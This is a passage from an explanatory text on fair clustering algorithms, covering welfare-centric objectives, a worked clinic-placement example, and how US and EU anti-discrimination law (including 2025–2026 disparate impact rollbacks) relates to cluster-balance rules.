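Dickerson and colleagues prove that this can make both groups better off than either proportional mixing or equal-cost clustering. In their example there are four centres and two regions very far apart, with equal numbers of Red and Blue people in each. In the first region, the two groups live far from each other, and mixing them means trips of at least $7r$, where $r$ is some fixed distance. In the second, mixing needs trips of no more than $2r$. If each group keeps to its own clusters, trips are at least $r$ in both regions, and exactly $r$ in the first. Each person's utility is

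$$(3r-\text{distance})+3r\times\text{balance},$$

where balance is 1 in a cluster with equal numbers of each group and 0 in a cluster with only one. With $r$ set to 1 km, the average utilities are as follows.

| Clustering | First region | Second region | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional mixing | At most 3 − 7 + 3 = −1 | At most 3 − 1 + 3 = 5 | At most 2 |
| Equal-cost | At most 3 − 1 + 0 = 2 | At most 3 − 1 + 0 = 2 | At most 2 |
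| Welfare-centric | 3 − 1 + 0 = 2 | At least 3 − 2 + 3 = 4 | At least 3 |

Proportional mixing requires mixing the groups in the first region, where the trips are very long. Equal-cost clustering does not mix them in the second region, even though doing so would add little travel. Welfare-centric clustering mixes them only in the second region, and both groups have an average utility of at least 3.

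The result is partly built into the setup, because a method that maximises welfare can never score lower on welfare than one that does not. The theorem shows that the difference can be large, at 50% or more here, in a fairly ordinary situation. The result also depends on how much people value a mixed cluster. The utility formula makes perfect mixing worth 3 km of travel. By the same arithmetic, mixing only the second region is sure to beat both other clusterings if perfect mixing is worth between 1 and 5 km. Somebody who values it at 10 km would mix both regions, and somebody who gives it no value would mix neither.

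### A formula for group disutility

Dickerson and colleagues did not supply an algorithm. *Welfare-Centric Clustering* supplies two, based on a narrower formula. It measures disutility, so lower numbers are better, and it scores each group as a whole:

$$D_h=\frac{1}{|C^h|}\Big(\lambda\sum_{j\in C^h}d(j,\phi(j))^p+(1-\lambda)\sum_{i\in S}|C_i|\,\nu(h,i)\Big).$$

The first sum is the group's total distance, or total squared distance for k-means. The second is a penalty for poor mixing. Here $\nu(h,i)$ is the amount by which group $h$'s share of cluster $i$ falls outside a permitted range around its population share $r_h$:

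$$\nu(h,i)=\max\left\{\frac{|C_i^h|}{|C_i|}-(r_h+a_h),\ (r_h-b_h)-\frac{|C_i^h|}{|C_i|},\ 0\right\}.$$

The tolerances $a_h$ and $b_h$ set how far a group's share of a cluster may be above or below its share of the population before the penalty starts. Multiplying the gap in shares by the size of the cluster gives the number of people from that group the cluster has in excess or is missing. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of distance relative to mixing.

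The planner then chooses how to combine the groups' $D_h$ values. The Rawlsian objective minimises the largest $D_h$, and with $\lambda=1$ it is the same as equal-cost clustering. The utilitarian objective minimises the sum of all the $D_h$. It adds up group averages, whereas k-median, which earlier sections also called utilitarian, adds up individual burdens. On the clinic road, a kilometre for one Red household would count as much as a kilometre for each of four Blue ones.

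Both objectives are NP-hard, even once the centres are in place. The Rawlsian algorithm therefore finds an approximate answer in two stages.

1. Choose the centres with any algorithm for equal-cost clustering, ignoring the mix.
2. Keep those centres and use a linear program to find the assignment with the lowest worst-group disutility. The program may split people between centres, so a network flow for each group then turns the fractions into whole people without increasing that group's total distance.

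The utilitarian algorithm works in much the same way. Its first stage uses ordinary clustering, with each person weighted by one divided by the size of their group.

For k-median, if the first stage has an approximation factor of $\rho$, the result is at most $2+\rho$ times the best possible value, plus a small extra term. As in the proof for Bera and colleagues' method, each cluster of the best welfare-centric clustering moves as a block to the nearest chosen centre. This cannot increase a group's total mixing penalty, because when two blocks merge, a surplus in one either adds to a surplus in the other or cancels part of a shortage.

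Each group's average distance after the move is at most twice its average in the best welfare-centric clustering, plus its average under the equal-cost centres. Let $OPT$ be the best possible value of the Rawlsian objective. The equal-cost average is at most $\rho\times OPT/\lambda$, because $\lambda$ times the distance cannot exceed the total disutility. Multiplying the distances by $\lambda$ and adding the penalty shows that each group's disutility is at most $(2+\rho)\,OPT$. For k-means, which squares the distances, the factor rises to $6+4\rho$.

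The extra term comes from rounding to whole people and is proportional to $k/n$. For the Rawlsian objective with two groups, the smaller of which is 20% of the population, it is at most $15k/n$. With ten clusters and 30,000 people, this bound is 0.005. With two clinics and fifteen households on the road, it is 2, so the guarantee is almost useless there, but the plans are easy to compare by hand.

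*Welfare-Centric Clustering* tested both algorithms on two census datasets and one of credit card clients, with 4 to 15 clusters. The comparison methods included ordinary k-means, equal-cost clustering (for the Rawlsian objective) and fair clustering under a bounded cost, which makes the mixing as good as it can within a cap on total clustering cost. The Rawlsian algorithm had the lowest worst-group disutility. The utilitarian algorithm performed about as well as the bounded-cost method when distance and mixing had equal weight, and matched or beat it at other weights. Clustering 10,000 to 20,000 records took roughly 15 to 55 seconds on a laptop.

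These tests scored every method by the disutility formula, which only the new algorithms were designed to minimise. The results are good evidence that the new algorithms lower this score, but not that they would make anyone better off.

A stronger argument against capping total cost is that a cap can rule out the more equal plan. Suppose 40 Blue, 10 Red and 10 Green people live in three villages, one for each group. Each village is 2 km from the others and 1 km from a crossroads in the middle, and there is money for one clinic. If the clinic is at the crossroads, everyone travels 1 km, for a total of 60 km. If it is in the Blue village, the total is 40 km, but Red and Green people travel 2 km each while Blue people do not travel at all. Both plans are perfectly mixed, because everybody uses the same clinic, but a cap of 50 km would rule out the crossroads.

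### Three plans for the clinics

The formula can compare three of the plans from earlier sections: the unconstrained one, the one with clinics at km 0 and km 10, and the cheapest mixed one. With no tolerance, any departure from one Red household in five counts. Under the unconstrained plan, the six households at the km 0 clinic should include 1.2 Red ones but include none. The nine at the km 4 clinic should include 1.8 but include three. Each gap is 1.2, so the total is 2.4, or 0.8 for each Red household.

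| Plan | Average trip, Blue / Red | Mixing penalty per household, Blue / Red | Worst-group disutility, $\lambda=0.5$ | Worst-group disutility, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained (km 0 and km 4) | 0 / 6 km | 0.2 / 0.8 | 3.4 | 1.32 |
| Clinic at km 10 (and km 0) | 2 / 0 km | 0.4 / 1.6 | **1.2** | 1.44 |
| Mixed (km 0 and km 4) | 0.67 / 7.33 km | 0 / 0 | 3.67 | **0.73** |

At $\lambda=0.5$, the clinic at km 10 ranks first by a wide margin. At $\lambda=0.1$, the mixed plan ranks first and the clinic at km 10 ranks last because it separates the two groups completely.

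The second result depends on measuring distance in kilometres. In metres, every distance is a thousand times larger, while the mixing penalty stays the same. At $\lambda=0.1$ the worst-group disutilities become about 601 for the unconstrained plan, 200 for the clinic at km 10 and 733 for the mixed plan. The clinic at km 10 now has the lowest worst-group disutility, although neither where people live nor how much they value mixing has changed.

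A full search would also consider other plans and can produce odd ones. With clinics at km 4 and km 10, suppose one Red household and four of the Blue households from km 4 use the clinic at km 10, while everybody else uses the one at km 4. Both clinics then have exactly the right mix, and each group travels 4 km on average. With distance in kilometres and $\lambda=0.1$, the worst-group disutility is 0.4, well below the 0.73 of the mixed plan with the least total travel. But total travel rises to 60 km, and two Red households would pass four Blue ones heading to the opposite clinic.

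### The choice of weight

In the road example, the weight is easier to understand as an exchange rate. One unit of mixing penalty counts as much as 1 km of travel at $\lambda=0.5$, and as much as 9 km at $\lambda=0.1$. Complete separation gives each Red household a penalty of 1.6, which is equivalent to a trip of 1.6 km at $\lambda=0.5$ and 14.4 km at $\lambda=0.1$. The mixed plan gives Red households an average trip of 7.33 km, so it beats the clinic at km 10 only if complete separation is worse for a Red household than travelling 7.33 km. This requires $\lambda$ to be below about 0.18. We can't use the formula to settle whether separation is that bad, because proportional mixing and equal-cost clustering already disagree about this.

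*Welfare-Centric Clustering* deals with the problem of units by rescaling the data. The mixing penalty is at most 2 per person, while distances have no upper limit, so in its experiments the distances are first scaled until the two are of similar size under ordinary k-means. For the clinics, this could mean dividing every distance by 1.2 km, and then it would not matter whether the health service used kilometres or metres.

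However, the rescaling makes the value of mixing depend on how far people would travel under the unconstrained plan. If every distance on the road doubled, the method would treat each household as willing to travel twice as far for the same mix. That might be reasonable for people used to long journeys, but it would be an assumption made without asking them.

Setting the tolerances also involves a moral choice. With no tolerance, the Red households incur a penalty for being too numerous at km 10 as well as for being absent from km 0. They might not see having a nearby clinic to themselves as a harm. *Welfare-Centric Clustering* allows a planner to count only under-representation, which halves the Red penalty for separation from 1.6 to 0.8. At $\lambda=0.1$, with distances in kilometres, the clinic at km 10 then scores 0.72, narrowly better than the mixed plan's 0.73.

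The formula also leaves out much of what made welfare attractive. Dickerson and colleagues wanted to count whatever a cluster brings and to let people differ in what they value. In the formula, a cluster brings only its mix of groups, and every member of a group has the same trade-off, so a clinic with a heart specialist scores no better than one without. *Welfare-Centric Clustering* accepts that later effects of the clusters may matter in practice, but somebody would have to measure and weight those effects to include them.

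Supporters of the welfare approach can reply that every definition involves such a trade-off, and that theirs makes it explicit. A strict mixing rule implies that no trip is too long for the right mix, and equal-cost clustering implies that the mix doesn't matter. Few people would agree with either claim if asked directly. With a weight, residents can at least ask why the health service thinks separation is as bad as a 14 km trip, and argue for a different figure. *Welfare-Centric Clustering* says that the people affected should help choose $\lambda$ and decide whether to use the Rawlsian or the utilitarian objective.

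Most residents would find it hard to say whether $\lambda$ should be 0.1 or 0.5. Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025), in *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, suggest showing decision-makers a few plans instead. They call this set a portfolio, and for every objective in some family it must contain a plan whose value is within a chosen factor of the best. One family runs from minimising the sum of the groups' distances to minimising the largest of them. In an example with one facility and three groups, switching from the ordinary objective to minimising the largest group distance cuts the worst-served group's average distance from 0.89 to about 0.55, but raises the average over all clients from 0.35 to 0.48.

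For this family, the portfolio grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, so even a planner with many groups would have a short list. Gupta and colleagues applied the idea to pharmacies in the United States, where profits from busy branches could subsidise new pharmacies in places that have none. Officials could then compare maps without first agreeing on a formula.

On the clinic road, with distances in kilometres and no tolerance, only two of the three plans in the table are ever best on worst-group disutility. The mixed plan is best at low values of $\lambda$ and the clinic at km 10 is best at high ones, so the health service could present just those two at a public meeting. Portfolios are less helpful when the planner can give each group any weight, because the number of plans may then grow exponentially with the number of groups. They also cover only the burdens included in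 the objectives. If no objective includes specialist care, residents could choose between the two plans without learning which clinic is likely to offer it.

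## What anti-discrimination law supports and what it does not

No US law requires every cluster to mirror the population, although Chierichetti and colleagues presented their rule as a version of disparate impact and many later papers on clustering do the same. A planner who uses race to create mixed clusters may break the law. The health service therefore still has a choice to discuss at a public meeting.

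US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when an employer refuses to hire women. Disparate impact is using a neutral practice that burdens one group disproportionately and has no adequate justification. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without having intended to discriminate.

### From a court case to a ratio

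The doctrine of disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had kept its Black workers in the lowest-paid department of a North Carolina power plant. It later opened the other departments to them, but entry required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before these requirements were doing the same jobs well without a diploma. The Supreme Court ruled that, whatever its intentions, Duke Power could not use requirements it had not shown to be related to the work.

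In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. A case now has up to three steps.

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by identifying an alternative that causes less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

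The four-fifths rule, in federal agencies' 1978 guidelines, gives the agencies a quick way to decide which employers to examine more closely. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 38% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.76, and an agency might investigate.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned this guideline into a definition. For them, a dataset has disparate impact if

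$$\frac{\Pr(C=\text{yes}\mid X=0)}{\Pr(C=\text{yes}\mid X=1)}\ \le\ 0.8,$$

where $C$ is the decision, $X=1$ is the majority group and $X=0$ is another group. They acknowledged that the Supreme Court had resisted any "rigid mathematical formula", and that an employer can justify a disparity.

They then used the balanced error rate to determine when a set of data makes such a disparity possible. This is the average of the error rates for the two groups when somebody guesses each person's group from the data. Guessing by coin toss gives a rate of 50%. Suppose an employer hires 50% of the majority and 40% of the minority, a ratio of exactly 0.8. Someone who guesses that everyone hired belongs to the majority and everyone rejected belongs to the minority misclassifies 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority. The balanced error rate is 45%, slightly better than chance. In general, if $\beta$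 is the fraction of the minority hired, a decision that fails the 80% test allows somebody to guess with a balanced error rate of at most $1/2-\beta/8$. So if nobody can guess much better than chance, the data cannot produce a large disparity.

This is the best argument for connecting the doctrine to mixed clusters. Under the unconstrained clinic plan, guessing that patients at km 0 are Blue and patients at km 4 are Red is correct for every Red household and half of the Blue ones, so the balanced error rate is 25%. Under the mixed plan, no guess based on the clinic does better than 50%. A decision that depends only on a person's cluster must then select both groups at the same rate.

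Chierichetti and colleagues cite Feldman and colleagues' version of the doctrine and translate it into a requirement of colour balance in each cluster. When the two groups are the same size, balance equals the four-fifths ratio. A cluster of 40 Red and 50 Blue people has a balance of 0.8, and an employer who hires only that cluster then hires Red people at 0.8 times the rate of Blue people. When the groups differ in size, the two numbers differ. *Probabilistic Fair Clustering* (Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues, 2020) more cautiously describes the later limits on each group's share of a cluster as an approximate form of equal selection rates, closely related to the percentage rule.

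### What the formula leaves out

A disparate impact case concerns an outcome for people, such as losing a job or being refused a loan. Belonging to an unbalanced cluster is not in itself such an outcome. If a bank sorts its customers into unbalanced clusters but never uses the clusters, the customers have no disparate impact case.

For the clinics, the most obvious outcome is travel, and the mixed plan slightly widens the gap between the groups' average trips. A lawyer complaining about Red households' trips would therefore have a slightly stronger case against the mixed plan than against the unconstrained one, even though the mixed plan follows the rule that researchers based on the doctrine. The lawyer would probably ask for a clinic at km 10, where equal-cost clustering would put one.

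A balanced final outcome is not always enough either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion passed a written exam at 68% of the white candidates' rate. The state then promoted enough of those who passed that 22.9% of all the Black candidates got a promotion, compared with 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the later promotions did not excuse the exam, because Title VII protects the individuals the exam had excluded. An employer who rejects whole clusters of applicants in an early round and makes up for the imbalance later, as Deepak P suggests, might face the same objection. The ruling gives some support to balancing every cluster, but only where being in a cluster can exclude somebody.

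The formula also leaves out justification. Bera and colleagues note that a disparity is illegal only if the decision-maker cannot justify it, and they give this as a reason to study how much clustering quality falls when clusters must be mixed. That loss is relevant to the third step of a case. On the road, an objector to the unconstrained plan could offer a clinic at km 10 as the less discriminatory alternative. The health service would reply that total travel would rise by a third, and a court would have to decide whether that justified refusing the alternative. A constraint in an algorithm has no such step, so it forces the change whether total travel rises by 1% or by 400%.

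Fair clustering algorithms may therefore be more useful for finding alternatives than for deciding whether discrimination occurred. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) describes how lenders searched for models that caused less disparity but still met their business needs. A bank that found such a model while preparing its defence was required to use it.

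Watkins and colleagues mainly object that computer scientists have mistaken an agency's rule of thumb, the four-fifths test, for the law. In court, failing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Judges give more weight to statistical significance, or whether chance could easily have produced the difference.

Either test can flag a gap that the other passes. Half of the Blue households go to the clinic at km 0 and none of the three Red ones do, so the ratio is 0, the worst possible. But three households picked at random from the fifteen would all belong to the km 4 clinic about 18% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence of anything other than chance. Now suppose an employer considers 10,000 applicants from each group and hires 50% of one and 48% of the other. The ratio is 0.96, which passes easily, yet chance would produce a gap that large only about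 once in 200 times.

Feldman and colleagues' formula also differs from the guideline by comparing each group with the majority instead of the group with the highest selection rate. If an employer hires 30% of the majority, 30% of one minority and 45% of another, the guideline gives a ratio of 0.67 for both the majority and the first minority. The formula gives ratios of 1 and 1.5 for the two minorities, so it detects no problem.

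Someone also has to choose the comparison population. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women applying to be firefighters in Brooklyn, where a court might compare the women hired with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Cases have failed because the plaintiff chose too broad a population. In clustering research, the comparison is nearly always with the dataset. If a bank has discouraged Red people from opening accounts, they may make up 20% of the city but only 5% of its customers. A clustering that exactly matches the customer proportions will then have clusters that are 5% Red.

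These distinctions easily get lost once software includes the formula. The fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues examined had at least 600,000 downloads in total by 2022. Aequitas applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 even to measures such as false positive rates, which the guideline does not cover. Fairlearn's developers deliberately suggested no threshold, but at least one user took the 80% figure from a rival toolkit.

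### How much disparity a tolerance of 0.2 allows

The tolerance of $\delta=0.2$ that Bera and colleagues based on the 80% rule does not guarantee a ratio of 0.8, even when the decision depends only on the cluster.

Suppose a decision-maker selects everyone in some of the clusters and nobody in the others. Let $r_h$ be group $h$'s share of the population and $s_h$ its share of the people selected. Each cluster keeps the group's share between $(1-\delta)r_h$ and $r_h/(1-\delta)$, so the selected clusters taken together do as well. If the decision-maker selects $M$ of $n$ people, group $h$'s selection rate is $s_hM/(r_hn)$. For any two groups $g$ and $h$, $M$ and $n$ cancel out, and

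$$\frac{\text{rate}_g}{\text{rate}_h}=\frac{s_g/r_g}{s_h/r_h}\ \ge\ \frac{1-\delta}{1/(1-\delta)}=(1-\delta)^2.$$

The tolerance applies twice because one group can be at its lower limit while the other is at its upper limit. With $\delta=0.2$, the guaranteed ratio is only 0.64. To guarantee 0.8, $\delta$ must be at most $1-\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.1056.

A cluster can reach this limit. Suppose a population has 500 Red and 400 Blue people, and one cluster has 40 Red and 50 Blue. The population is 56% Red and the cluster is 44% Red, which puts the cluster at the lowest Red share and the highest Blue share allowed. An employer who hires everyone in this cluster and no one else hires 8% of Red people and 12.5% of Blue people, so the Red hiring rate is 0.64 times the Blue rate.

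With only two groups, the limits don't always allow such a large difference, but the ratio can still fall below four-fifths. The lowest possible ratio is 0.67 if the groups are the same size, as in the earlier example of 40 Red and 60 Blue people, and 0.75 if the population is 80% Blue, as on the clinic road.

In one respect, though, limits on the clusters protect applicants more than the guideline does. Suppose an employer hires 95% of Blue applicants and 90% of Red ones. The ratio of hiring rates is 0.95, which satisfies the guideline, although the employer rejects Red applicants twice as often. If the employer accepts or rejects whole clusters with $\delta=0.2$, the limits also apply to the rejected clusters, so neither group's rejection rate can be more than $1/0.64$, or about 1.56, times the other's.

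### Using race to prevent a racial disparity

Chierichetti and colleagues informally describe disparate impact as requiring that a decision not explicitly use protected attributes and not have disproportionately different results for different groups. The first requirement belongs to disparate treatment. A page later, they explain that an algorithm that ignores colour can produce very unfair clusters, so "we must explicitly use the protected attribute to find a fair solution". This avoids a disparate impact problem but creates a disparate treatment problem.

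US employment law limits this kind of correction. The 1991 act that wrote disparate impact into Title VII also made it illegal to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race or sex. Nor does Title VII require employers to give a group preferential treatment because its share of the workforce differs from its share of the community. The law therefore does not require a workforce, let alone a cluster, to mirror the population.

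The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. A large statistical disparity was not enough, since the exam might have been justified. An employer who reassigns people between clusters as soon as a ratio falls below 0.8 is also acting on a statistical disparity alone.

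The Constitution further limits public bodies. A government that classifies people by race must show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, and few policies pass this test. In *Parents Involved* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected school assignment plans in Seattle and Louisville that worked much like proportional mixing. In Louisville, about 34% of pupils were Black, and the district wanted each ordinary school to have between 15% and 50% Black pupils. At $\delta=0.2$, Bera and colleagues' rule would have required between 27% and 42.5%, a narrower range than the district's.

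Justice Anthony Kennedy, who cast the deciding vote, did not accept that public bodies must ignore race altogether. He objected to assigning individual children to schools by race, but thought a district could still choose sites for new schools strategically or draw attendance zones with a general awareness of neighborhood demographics.

Kennedy's distinction separates the clustering rules quite neatly.

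| Rule | Does colour affect where the clinics go? | Does a household's own colour affect which clinic it uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional mixing | It can | Yes |
| Equal-cost clustering | Yes | No |
| Centre representation | Yes, through a quota | No |
| Welfare-centric clustering | Yes | Yes, if mixing has any weight |
| Entitlement | No | No |

The mixed plan sends one Red household past the clinic at km 4 to the one at km 0 so that the farther clinic has a Red patient. This is the kind of individual assignment that Kennedy rejected. Equal-cost clustering uses colour only to decide where to build, which is closer to choosing a site for a school. That is probably easier to defend, but by no means safe. In a 2023 case on Harvard admissions, the Court took a stricter view of race-conscious policies and repeated that racial balancing for its own sake is unconstitutional. Since 1995, it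 has also applied its strictest test to electoral districts whenever race was the predominant reason for where a line was drawn. A court might decide that race predominates in the same way when an optimiser moves a clinic only because of the colour of the people nearby.

Some legal scholars think there is more room for race-aware design than this suggests. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim argues that correcting a biased model while building it is different from giving someone a preference, because nobody is entitled to the results of a flawed model. *Ricci* offers some support, since the Court said employers may consider, before they use a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that the law permits some uses of race inside an algorithm, such as working out which other facts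 are good predictors for different groups.

These arguments are strong when a bank audits its clusters by race and then drops a misleading measurement, such as gaps in employment, for everybody. They are weaker when a method uses each person's race to choose their cluster. Fairlet algorithms do this by design, because they cannot form a pair without knowing that one member is Red and the other Blue.

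The Supreme Court has recognized the risk that disparate impact liability could encourage quotas. *Inclusive Communities* (2015) concerned where Texas allocated tax credits for low-income housing, a question of location like the placement of the clinics. The state had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units in areas where less than 10% of residents were white, and for 37.4% of those in areas where more than 90% were. The Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. But it said that a statistical disparity is not enough unless a policy caused it, and warned that remedies with racial targets could raise constitutional questions. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) describes these limits as safeguards against "abusive" cases. The plaintiffs later lost because they could not identify a specific policy that had caused the disparity.

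### US law at the end of 2026

Since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning disparate impact. Executive Order 14281, issued that April, directs agencies to eliminate this kind of liability as far as possible. According to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026), the order holds that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes". But a president cannot repeal a statute, so the order's effect on each part of the doctrine depends on that part's legal source.

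The law on disparate impact is weakest for organisations that receive federal money, such as schools, transport agencies and hospitals. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids them to discriminate by race, but the rules on disparate impact came from agency regulations, which agencies can withdraw. The Justice Department rescinded its rules in December 2025 (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*). The Transportation Department announced the same step in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department also issued a final rule in 2026 (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

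If the clinics were in the United States and had federal funding, the relevant rule would be the health department's. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce the Title VI regulations on disparate impact, so the Red households already depended on an agency to act for them. Under Title VI, they would now have to show that the health service meant to disadvantage them, which a planner who only wanted to minimise total travel did not.

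Credit law has also changed, but the change is being challenged. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and its regulation had included an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records that a final rule of April 2026 removed the test and stated that the act does not recognise disparate impact. According to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*, the CFPB reasoned that the act lacks wording found in some other anti-discrimination laws. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court had relied on such wording in the housing act, which forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race.

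Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, effective July 2026. In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the organisations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such lawsuit.

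The same CFPB rule bars lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which lenders had designed for groups with poor access to loans. Lenders therefore have less reason to balance clusters by race, because an unbalanced result now carries less federal legal risk, and more reason to worry that the balancing itself will count as disparate treatment.

Housing and employment law are harder to change. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed removing its disparate impact regulations and leaving the question to the courts (HUD, 2026). But the Supreme Court based *Inclusive Communities* on the Fair Housing Act itself. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* concludes that removing the regulations would leave the protection in place but make it harder to enforce. In employment, the doctrine is in the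 text of Title VII, so workers can still sue even if federal agencies stop pursuing these cases.

States have their own laws too. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. Illinois passed a law in 2024 that forbids employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. An employer who clusters applicants by neighbourhood could break that law without knowing anyone's race.

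A company that operates nationwide may therefore need to avoid racial disparities in one state while federal agencies discourage it from using race to do so. Methods that ignore group labels when assigning people to clusters, and use them only to check the results, are the easiest to reconcile with both demands, but they cannot guarantee a particular mix of groups in each cluster.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

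European Union law has a similar doctrine, called indirect discrimination. Its directive on racial equality covers neutral practices that would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. It applies to healthcare, education, housing and services as well as jobs, so it would cover the clinics.

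In a 2015 case from Bulgaria, the EU's Court of Justice considered a decision that affected a whole neighbourhood. An electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, but at about 1.7 metres in other districts. The company said that people in the Roma district had tampered with their meters. A shopkeeper there who was not Roma complained, and the Court held that she could rely on the directive because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours. It told the Bulgarian court to consider, among other things, whether the company could have prevented tampering in a less offensive way.

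A clustering algorithm might well have grouped the same district into one cluster. That cluster would fail a proportional mixing requirement because most of its residents were Roma. The Court examined how the company had treated the residents and did not object to where they lived. Moving some Roma households into another billing zone would have improved the mix but left the high meters in place.

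Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that no fixed formula could reproduce this kind of judgment. The Court of Justice has never settled on a single test, so judges decide case by case which groups to compare, what counts as a disadvantage and how large a gap has to be. They often rely on common sense where statistics are missing. Wachter and colleagues value some of this flexibility, because what counts as unfair depends on the setting. They also accept that it makes the law hard for companies to follow, and that people may never notice discrimination by an algorithm as they would discrimination by an employer.

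A British case that reached the Court in the 1990s concerned a rule that employees could complain of unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, about 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this requirement, a ratio of 0.89, which would pass the American guideline. But 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women did not meet it, so women were 1.38 times as likely to lack protection. The Court said that the gap did not appear considerable on its face, but that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted for a long time. No value of $\delta$ can express persistence, which depends on what happened in other years.

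EU law also restricts corrections that use group membership. In 1995 the Court rejected a rule in the German city of Bremen that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women were under-represented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule because that one allowed candidates to be considered individually, so a man could be chosen if there were specific reasons in his favour. An algorithm that must meet a quota in every cluster does not allow this unless somebody can override it.

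Wachter and colleagues propose that companies routinely report a statistical measure, conditional demographic disparity, which judges could use as evidence. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of those accepted, within categories that make the comparison meaningful. If women are 50% of the rejected applicants and 30% of the accepted ones, there is a disparity. It may disappear within each type of job, for example because more women applied for the most competitive posts. A judge would then have to decide whether the type of job was a legitimate reason for the difference or part of the problem.

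## Which definitions can be satisfied together, and at what cost

The law does not specify which definition of fairness to use, so a cautious planner might try to satisfy several at once. The three main plans for the clinic road show how hard this can be.

| Plan | Clinics at | Total distance | Blue average | Red average | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | km 0 and km 4 | 18 km | 0 km | 6 km | 1 |
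| Equal-cost | km 0 and km 10 | 24 km | 2 km | 0 km | 1.33 |
| Mixed | km 0 and km 4 | 30 km | 0.67 km | 7.33 km | 1.67 |

The equal-cost plan also satisfies centre representation, entitlement and the neighbourhood condition. It fails only proportional mixing, because everyone who uses the clinic at km 10 is Red. The mixed plan does much worse on the other definitions. It has no Red site, it gives the Red households the longest average trip in the table, and it sends one Red household 10 km when its neighbourhood radius is 6 km.

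### Mixed clusters with representative centres

Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering*, asked whether one clustering can have both mixed clusters and centres from every group. They count a centre only if somebody uses it. Otherwise, in the road example, the health service could name km 4 and km 10 as its sites and send all fifteen households to km 4. That clinic would have exactly the right mix, the empty one at km 10 would count as the Red site, and total travel would be 42 km. When every centre must be used, the plan with the shortest total travel that meets both fairness requirements has clinics at km 0 and km 10. Its total is 52 km, a price of fairness of 2.89.

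They proved that, for k-center, anyone with a mixed clustering can add centre representation at a limited cost.

1. Start with a mixed clustering in which nobody is more than $R$ from their centre. Every cluster has at least one member of each group, because the rule's lower limits are above zero.
2. In each cluster, pick a member of a group that still needs a centre, and move the centre to that person's location. The old centre was within $R$ of this person and of everyone else in the cluster, so nobody is more than $2R$ from the new one.
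3. If some groups still need centres, divide a cluster among several new ones, dealing out each group's members as evenly as possible. Because people are indivisible, a cluster can end up outside its limits by at most two people.

In the road example, this procedure could move the clinic from km 0 to km 10, where its one Red patient lives. The longest trip would still be 10 km, but the total distance would double from 30 to 60 km, which is possible because the theorem limits only the longest trip.

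The reverse does not work, because adding mixing to a clustering that already has representative centres can raise the clustering cost without limit. Some people may have to be assigned to centres far away from them.

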